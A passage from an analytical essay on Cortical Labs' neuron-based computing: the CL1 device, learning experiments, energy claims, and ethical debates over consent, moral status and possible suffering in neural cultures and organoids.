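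Even with these controls, choosing the top 1% of trials by score inflates the figures, because high-scoring trials will usually contain many correct moves, even if some were lucky. The rise across runs is harder to explain this way, but it was smaller in the top 10%, from 35% to 42%. This stage used only five cultures, and the significance tests use trials as the unit of analysis, much as the DishBrain study used sessions.

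Zhou and colleagues call the work an initial proof of concept and say it is unknown whether the method can handle richer input. The work is still better evidence of useful control than Pong was, because they tested many settings and found that the cultures drifted further below chance with the worst ones.

### The CL1 and its demonstrations

The Honda study ran on the CL1, which Cortical Labs launched in March 2025. The computer houses neurons on an electrode chip, along with pumps, gas mixing, temperature control and filtration. Cortical Labs says the machine can keep the cells alive for up to six months. HotHardware's *Cortical Labs Ships $35K Bio-Computer With Human Brain Cells For AI Research* gives a price of $35,000, or $20,000 each in a rack of 30. Customers can also rent one remotely for $300 a week, according to TechRadar's *What a deal! You can now rent human brain cells*. Renters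 write programs in Python and run them through a browser, according to Cortical Labs' *Cortical Cloud*.

In the Honda study, only one of the four groups of cultures relied on the machine's built-in pump to change the nutrient medium. Staff changed it by hand every day for the other three.

The best-known demonstration, which Cortical Labs promotes on its website, is a video of a CL1 running the 1993 shooting game Doom. A student "on the other side of the world" trained the unit, according to *Living computers*, an interview with Hon Weng Chong. The company's other demonstrations in 2026 included a robot dog and the HIVE, an installation of 15 units.

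Demonstrations like these show that people can connect neurons to new software and devices. They are poor evidence of what the neurons contribute, because the software that translates between a game and a chip can do much of the learning. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the translation fixed in both directions. A convincing Doom result would need the same precaution and a comparison with a chip without neurons.

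In March 2026, Cortical Labs announced small data centres in Melbourne and Singapore with the data centre company DayOne. Bloomberg's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026) described the technology as "years or decades away from challenging mainstream technology". The Singapore prototype, a rack of 20 CL1 units at the National University of Singapore, was first shown on 6 August. NUS Medicine (2026), the university's medical school, presented it as a way to expand AI capacity with much less power.

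News reports differ on how many neurons the rack contains. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) gives 16 million, which fits TechRadar's figure of 800,000 per unit. Tom's Hardware's *Human brain cells set to power two new data centers* gives 200,000 per unit, or 4 million for the rack. The university's announcement gives no count. In the Honda study, Cortical Labs' researchers put 200,000 neurons on each chip that combined cortical and hippocampal cells, so about 4 million is the better estimate, assuming the Singapore chips were prepared the same way. The figure of 800,000 matches DishBrain's mouse cultures and may have been carried over from them.

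### Does biology need less data and energy?

Kagan argues that neurons learn from less data and use less energy than silicon systems. Part of the argument concerns what a single cell can do. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Patel, Tanveer et al., 2025), a review Kagan co-wrote, explains that a neuron's branches filter and combine signals before the cell fires. Researchers needed an artificial network with five to eight hidden layers to imitate the input and output of one human pyramidal neuron.

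But a computer can use this complexity only through the electrodes that connect it to the neurons. The chips in the Honda study had 60 electrodes for as many as 200,000 neurons, or about one for every 3,300.

Kagan's papers make narrower claims than his company's advertising. Cortical Labs says its systems need "minimal energy and training data to master complex tasks", but no culture has mastered a complex task in the published experiments. The papers he co-wrote do not claim that cultures outperform fully trained AI, and Patel and colleagues acknowledge that brain-inspired silicon chips currently scale better and are more robust. Chong, too, says biological computing "supplements AI in areas where data is sparse".

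The best energy figures come from an appendix to the Honda study, for which Zhou and colleagues collected 96,186 power readings from 67 CL1 units over two days. The median was 22.7 watts, including life support. They contrast this with 579 to 641 watts for a workstation with a graphics processor, but say that computation per watt can't be compared fairly because nobody yet knows how to measure a culture's computing capacity.

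The CL1's low power use is less impressive when compared with a human brain's. A brain runs on about 20 watts and has some 86 billion neurons. A CL1 uses slightly more power to support 200,000, roughly half a million times as much per neuron. Most of that power presumably goes to life support and electronics, and larger cultures could spread it over more neurons. For now, though, the brain's efficiency is little evidence that the device is efficient.

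Energy per task is a better test than power. A half-hour trial at 22.7 watts uses about 11 watt-hours. The DQN agent in the same study had a hidden layer of only eight units, and a laptop drawing 30 watts could probably train it for 1,000 runs in about a minute, using half a watt-hour. On that estimate, the agent would get a better final score with about a twentieth of the energy. The CL1's figure also excludes the energy used during the two months the cells spent maturing on the chip. A trained culture dies within months and nobody can copy it, while a trained program can run for years on any number of machines.

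The Singapore announcement has the same gap. The Next Web's *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* (2026) puts the power of each unit at about 25 watts, so 20 units draw about 500 watts. The article's first version mistakenly gave the full rack's power as that of a single unit. Low power is an advantage only if the rack does something useful with it, and the article notes that the partners published no benchmark and no figure for how much work the rack does per watt.

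In the 2022 paper, Kagan and colleagues suggested that a general form of SBI might arrive before artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. That now looks very unlikely. By late 2026, AI systems on silicon were doing long software projects and proving major mathematical theorems, while the cultures in Kagan's largest optimisation study were searching 36 squares for food. Even if neurons learn more from each example, AI developers have made up the difference with more data and computing power, but researchers have no comparable way to scale up a culture.

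### Organoids, engineered circuits and drug tests

In a 2025 article, *Two roads diverged*, Kagan described two ways to build more capable cultures. One is organoid intelligence (OI), which uses brain organoids. Patel and colleagues explain that organoids reproduce some of the cell types and spatial organisation of a developing brain. In the other, which Kagan calls bioengineered intelligence, researchers choose the cells and control how they connect.

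An organoid organises itself, so researchers get a richer structure without designing it, but they have less control over the result. An engineered circuit is easier to control and repeat, but its designers need to know which features of a brain matter for learning. Cortical Labs' products are closer to engineered circuits. NUS Medicine refers to "brain-like organoids" in its announcement, but the CL1 cultures in the Honda study were not organoids.

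Either route has to produce more consistent results. *Neuromorphic Devices and Computing for Sensing, Memory, and Control*, a review from August 2026, concludes that the field still needs work on measurable learning, interfaces, the consistency of cultures and the reproducibility of findings. That is probably too harsh on learning, given the DishBrain and Honda controls, but the concern about reproducibility is fair. Most of the evidence for goal-directed learning in Kagan's systems comes from his own company and its collaborators.

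Drug testing and disease modelling may be more realistic uses than general computing, because a culture can be valuable there without outperforming silicon. Researchers can make neurons from a patient's own cells, which lets them study a disease in human tissue with the relevant genes. They can already measure whether a drug makes cultured neurons fire more or less. With a closed loop, they can also test whether the drug changes how well the network uses information to control something.

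Such a test would compare treated and untreated cultures on the same task, ideally with several doses and cells from several donors. It would be hard to interpret because, in the Honda results, changing the stimulation settings was enough to turn improvement into decline. A culture that performs badly after treatment might be responding to the drug or might need different settings. Researchers would have to test each drug under several settings, and on enough separate cultures to distinguish its effect from ordinary differences between cultures.

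## Kagan's proposals for the ethics of neural cultures

Drug testing is also central to Kagan's ethical case for neural cultures, because tests on cultures could replace some tests on animals. He made that case in March 2022, about seven months before *Neuron* published the DishBrain paper. The bioethicist Tsutomu Sawai and his co-authors had surveyed the ethical issues that brain organoids raise, proposed a way to test organoids for consciousness, and urged caution while it remains uncertain whether they are conscious. In *Neurons Embodied in a Virtual World*, Kagan, Duc and colleagues (2022) rejected the test and argued against restricting research without evidence of consciousness.

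### The case against early restrictions

The proposed test was the perturbational complexity index (PCI), which researchers use to look for signs of consciousness in patients who cannot respond. A magnetic pulse stimulates the patient's cortex, and the index measures how hard the resulting pattern of activity is to compress. The index is high when the activity spreads widely and differs from region to region, as it usually does in people who are awake, and low when the activity stays local or looks the same everywhere.

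Kagan and colleagues argue that in a flat culture or a single organoid, the index would show only how well the cells are connected. They compare the test to disturbing an ants' nest, which may make the arrangement of the ants more complex but leads nobody to conclude that the nest is conscious. The example shows that a high score cannot establish consciousness by itself, but the score may still be informative for organoids, which resemble a brain much more than an ants' nest does. However, Milford and colleagues, who disagree with Kagan about precaution, also doubt that anyone could interpret a score for DishBrain.

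Sawai's group also appealed to the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that people should guard against a serious harm before they are certain of it. Kagan and his co-authors reply that the principle does not justify restrictions without clear evidence of consciousness. Restrictions could also delay treatments and prolong experiments on rodents and monkeys.

They propose instead that researchers treat each tissue like an animal of similar complexity. They compare flat cultures to hydrozoans, simple water animals related to jellyfish, and the most complex organoids to arthropods, such as insects and crabs. Most countries give arthropods little or no protection. They would give human cells no special treatment, because the human neurons had only slightly outplayed the mouse neurons at Pong.

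The comparison with arthropods has become less reassuring since then. Zimmer (2025) reported in *The New York Times* that hundreds of scientists had signed a 2024 declaration of "a realistic possibility of conscious experience" in many animals, including honeybees. Some organoids contain more neurons than a honeybee's brain. Neuron counts are a crude guide, because a bee's brain is far more organised and controls a body. But if bees may be conscious, Kagan's rule that complexity determines protection supports some caution about the largest organoids.

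Kagan and his co-authors are also more confident than their argument justifies. They argue that researchers need better ways to test organoids for consciousness, but then end by describing organoids as a research model that "does not experience suffering".

### Benefits, donors and public debate

Sawai then became Kagan's co-author on *The technology, opportunities, and challenges of Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, written with Gyngell, Lysaght, Victor Cole and the philosopher Julian Savulescu. The paper sets out a broader ethical programme.

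Their argument about animals rests on the subsidiarity principle, under which researchers should run a test on whatever has the lowest moral status and can still answer the question. Moral status means mattering morally for one's own sake. If a culture feels nothing, it should replace a mouse wherever it would give equally useful results. This condition is hard to meet because drug developers would first need evidence that effects on cultures predict effects on patients. The number of animals spared also depends on the source of the neurons, because producing more mouse cultures means killing more animals, a problem that using human stem cells avoids.

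The argument works for medical research but not for all of Cortical Labs' business, because a culture that plays Doom or sits in a data centre spares no animals. For computing, the 2023 review proposes a different benefit, lower carbon emissions, and compares the human brain with a supercomputer that needs 9.9 million watts. The CL1's energy use does not yet support this claim.

The stem cells used to grow neurons come from human donors. Giving blood or a skin sample carries little risk, and a few donors can supply many chips because stem cells keep multiplying. Kagan and his co-authors still expect informed consent to be difficult, since donors would have to understand what these systems might do. They want donors to have time to reflect and a chance to negotiate fair terms.

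Later uses of donated cells may be harder to handle than the donation itself. Someone who gives blood for epilepsy research might object to a company selling computers that contain neurons grown from their cells. Withdrawing consent would do little if the company had already sold the cells. *Brain organoids and organoid intelligence* (Hartung, Morales Pantoja and Smirnova, 2024) discusses an alternative called "consent for governance". Donors would agree to a system for managing their cells over time, so they would not have to foresee every use when they donate.

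The 2023 review also warns that most stem cell lines come from people of European ancestry, so drug results may not hold for other people. Kagan and his co-authors recommend using cells from more diverse donors and, later, from the patients themselves. Their argument about price is less convincing. They expect companies to help lower prices because industry "inherently has a predisposition to work towards more affordable solutions". But companies with patents can also profit from high prices, and Kagan is an inventor on patents in this field.

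For the remaining risks, the group proposes anticipatory governance, in which researchers, ethicists and the public discuss a technology while it is still being developed. They recommend it when nobody can reliably predict the risks and specialists may not agree on what the technology is. They prefer it to strict precaution, partly because they think researchers will probably find suitable tests for moral status only by developing SBI further. They may be right, but this means building more capable cultures before anyone can tell whether those cultures matter morally.

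### How the framework would treat one culture

Kagan's next ethics paper, *Embodied Neural Systems Can Enable Iterative Investigations of Morally Relevant States* (Kagan, Loeffler and colleagues, 2024), is about how to find such tests. It begins with a problem in human research. People have to report an experience before scientists can study it, and reporting involves language or movement, as well as attention and memory. This makes it hard to separate the brain activity behind the experience from the activity behind the report. Simple cultures could show which supposed signs of consciousness appear without any of these abilities.

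Together with the 2023 review, the paper gives a rough procedure:

1. Researchers agree on terms and choose a property that matters morally. The 2024 paper focuses on phenomenal consciousness. The 2023 review suggests "evaluative sophistication", the capacity for a wide range of experiences that feel good or bad. On that view, even human-like intelligence would not be enough for moral status.
2. They choose a measurable sign of the property and look for it in people, animals and cultures of varying complexity.
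3. They record where the sign is absent as well as where it appears. A sign that appears only in people may depend on structures that only people have. A sign that appears in a very simple culture is a poor marker of consciousness by itself.
4. If more complex cultures begin to show credible signs, they receive stricter ethical scrutiny.
5. Researchers, ethicists and the public discuss where the moral limits should be.

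A flat culture of 200,000 neurons on a CL1, like those that searched for food in the Honda study, shows goal-directed behaviour and learns a little. Kagan and his co-authors would take both facts into account but, because of cases like blindsight, would not treat them as proof of experience. Kagan also does not accept criticality as a sufficient sign of experience, and he rejects the PCI for flat cultures. Under his framework, the culture would probably fall under the usual rules for human tissue and get no protection for its own sake.

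That verdict is sensible for such a small and simple network, but it does not come from a test for consciousness. The procedure is better at ruling out false signs than at confirming a true one. Suppose a sign that tracks consciousness in patients is absent from flat cultures but appears in a large organoid. The organoid might be conscious, or the sign might be unreliable, as Kagan concluded about criticality. Kagan and colleagues do not say how much evidence would trigger protection or what that protection would be.

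Memory may be a useful warning sign. Insoo Hyun, a bioethicist at the Hastings Center, told Zimmer that he would be more concerned about "memory, and a continuity of experience" than about how today's organoids respond to pain signals. A more complex system might remember those signals and dread their return. The DishBrain cultures appeared to relearn Pong in each session, so they seem to lack this continuity. But a useful biological computer would have to retain what it learned, so commercial progress would bring cultures closer to having the kind of memory that worries Hyun.

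It is also unclear who would decide when a culture needs protection. A university ethics committee can review a laboratory's experiments, but customers can rent a CL1 by the week and stimulate its cells with their own programs. Kagan's three papers, published before the CL1 was released, do not assign responsibility for such cases.

### Organoid intelligence and the Baltimore Declaration

Kagan has also supported work on organoids, although his company's published experiments use flat cultures. In February 2022 he took part in the first workshop on organoid intelligence, and he co-authored its report (Morales Pantoja, Smirnova and colleagues, 2023).

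The participants also issued a public call for research, *The Baltimore declaration toward the exploration of organoid intelligence* (Hartung, Smirnova and colleagues, 2023). It urges scientists to explore organoids for computing and medicine, and says researchers must watch for any possibility of consciousness and "mitigate and safeguard against this". Thomas Hartung, Lena Smirnova and Itzy Morales Pantoja drafted the text, and Kagan is one of the 43 authors who approved it. Its commitment to safeguard against consciousness goes further than his own ethics papers, which concentrate on detecting it. But the declaration sets no limits on experiments and makes nobody responsible for enforcing its principles.

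Kagan also co-wrote the longer research plan that introduced organoid intelligence in 2023. It proposed "embedded ethics", in which ethicists join a research team and examine problems as they arise. Researchers would describe a planned use, ethicists would analyse it, and members of the public with different moral views would evaluate it. Their evaluations would inform the next stage of the work.

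Ethicists inside a team can learn about problems early, when the plan is still easy to change. They may also find it hard to oppose a project that employs them. Embedded ethics is therefore a poor substitute for outside reviewers who can stop an experiment.

In November 2025, Paola Arlotta of Harvard and 16 other scientists called for worldwide oversight of organoid research, Zimmer reported. One of them, Sergiu Pașca of Stanford, said that "attributing intelligence to cells in a dish is ludicrous". He wanted the rules to reflect what organoids are, not what people fear or hope they might become.

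### Could a better DishBrain suffer?

Milford and colleagues challenge Kagan using the free energy principle, the theory behind his own experiment. Friston, a co-author of the DishBrain paper, and the neuropsychologist Mark Solms have used the principle to explain consciousness. In their account, rising uncertainty feels unpleasant and falling uncertainty feels pleasant. If DishBrain were conscious in this way, the unpredictable stimulation after each miss could feel unpleasant.

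Milford and colleagues use four conditions from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger to judge whether that would amount to suffering. Metzinger has called for a global moratorium on creating artificial systems that might suffer.

| Metzinger's condition | How Milford and colleagues apply it to DishBrain |
|---|---|
| The system has conscious experiences | Doubtful with about a million neurons, but possible in a more complex successor |
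| It has a model of itself, so that it experiences the suffering as its own | An open question, though a rudimentary self-model is conceivable because the system adapts to its environment |
| It has preferences, and feels bad when they are frustrated | Prediction errors would feel bad, if the theory is right |
| It cannot distance itself from the bad feeling | They see no reason to think that it could |

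They conclude that the experiment provides no clear evidence of suffering, but that researchers should avoid building systems that may be able to suffer. They think a moratorium on all related research may go too far. Instead, they want limits on the number and types of neurons, the uses of the cultures and the length of experiments. The limits would stay in place until there is some consensus on what consciousness is, how to measure it and how much suffering is acceptable.

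Kagan can accept that neurons reduce surprise without accepting that they feel it. Friston did not originally develop the free energy principle as a theory of consciousness, and he and Solms do not think every predictive process is conscious. The argument for a self-model is also weak, because a Pong program adapts to its environment too. Still, it is fair to ask the DishBrain team about a theory that one of its members helped develop. Cortical Labs also made the question harder to dismiss by writing in a 2021 post, quoted by Milford and colleagues, that "we don't know what we're making".

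Kagan's 2024 paper does not cite their article, but it contains a general reply. Kagan and colleagues say there is no evidence that simple cultures have morally relevant states, and that studying cultures can help researchers learn where such states begin. Milford and colleagues also want more research. They disagree mainly about what to do in the meantime. Kagan would let development continue unless credible signs of such states appear, while his critics would restrict it until people know how to recognise those signs. The critics do not say how many neurons would be too many, so their limits would be hard to apply.

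Nestor and Wilson (2025), in *Assessing the Utility of Organoid Intelligence*, worry that precaution based on speculation could lead to unnecessary regulation. They want researchers to abandon the term "organoid intelligence", and they argue that equating organised electrical activity with sentience is a category mistake. They also argue that organoids lack a brain's structure and do not interact with an environment through senses and movement. The argument about interaction is weaker for DishBrain because it uses a closed loop.

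The evidence for pain in animals gives a better reason to doubt that cultures suffer. Scientists who argue that crabs or insects feel pain look for pain receptors connected to brain regions that combine information, and for behaviour such as guarding a wound or seeking a painkiller. A flat culture on a chip has none of these. Theories of consciousness do not settle the matter, because there are more than twenty and nobody has validated a measure for borderline cases. Philosophers who believe that all matter has a trace of consciousness would still have to show that a culture's experience is morally important. Suffering in today's cultures is therefore possible only in the weak sense that nobody can rule it out, which is a poor basis for strict limits.

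The position could change as organoids become larger and more complex. In *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids*, Wood, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that many researchers have been too quick to dismiss the possibility that organoids could be conscious. Scientists are developing ways to give organoids blood vessels and immune cells, and some organoids already produce electrical patterns similar to those of premature infants. Wood and colleagues ask why consciousness should not appear as organoids develop other brain functions.

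One possible answer is that some functions need the whole organ. Heart organoids beat, as Wood and colleagues point out, but they do not circulate blood around a body. Nobody knows whether consciousness is more like beating or circulation, so their argument justifies continued checks but gives only weak grounds to expect consciousness. They limit the argument to organoids that combine several brain regions, which excludes the flat cultures on a CL1, though they mistakenly describe the neurons that played Pong as organoids.

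### Company interests and government money

Kagan is helping to write ethical norms for a technology that his company, Cortical Labs, sells. He discloses this in his papers. In the 2022 commentary, he and Daniela Duc declared that they worked for the company, and the authors reported no other competing interests. In the 2023 review, he also declared shares in the company and patents related to the subject. He may have acquired some of these interests between the two papers.

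Kagan's conflict of interest does not make his arguments wrong, and several of his co-authors are university ethicists. It matters most where the framework leaves room for judgment, such as how much evidence should trigger protection. A low threshold could prevent Cortical Labs from selling a product. People outside the company should therefore set the threshold before testing begins, so that nobody can dismiss evidence because protecting the culture would be inconvenient.

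Security funding raises a further question about what the cultures are for. In July 2023, the Office of National Intelligence and a defence science centre announced the results of Australia's National Intelligence and Security Discovery Research Grants, according to *Outcomes announced*, released by the government's grants service, RGS (2023). The programme supports research that "addresses intelligence and national security interests", according to the University of Melbourne's *National Intelligence and Security Discovery Research Grants (NISDRG)*.

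One grant, worth almost A$600,000, went to a project that Adeel Razi led at Monash University in collaboration with Cortical Labs. Monash University's *Research to merge human brain cells with AI secures prestigious grant funding* does not give the company's share of the money. The project was to study how neurons keep learning new skills without losing old ones, and to use the findings to build better AI. The university said machines such as self-driving cars, autonomous drones and delivery robots need this ability. Razi said the research could give Australia "a significant strategic advantage". Another version of the announcement is headlined *Research to merge human brain cells with AI secures national defence funding*.

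Kagan welcomed the grant as a chance to create new capabilities, learn how human intelligence works and help a new field grow in Australia. His comment in the announcement does not mention military or intelligence uses, and his ethics papers focus on medicine, computing and robotics. Anticipatory governance should also cover security uses, because a donor willing to support drug research might refuse to contribute to autonomous drones. The project's scientific aim also bears on moral status, since a culture that kept its skills for long periods would have more of the continuity that concerns Hyun.
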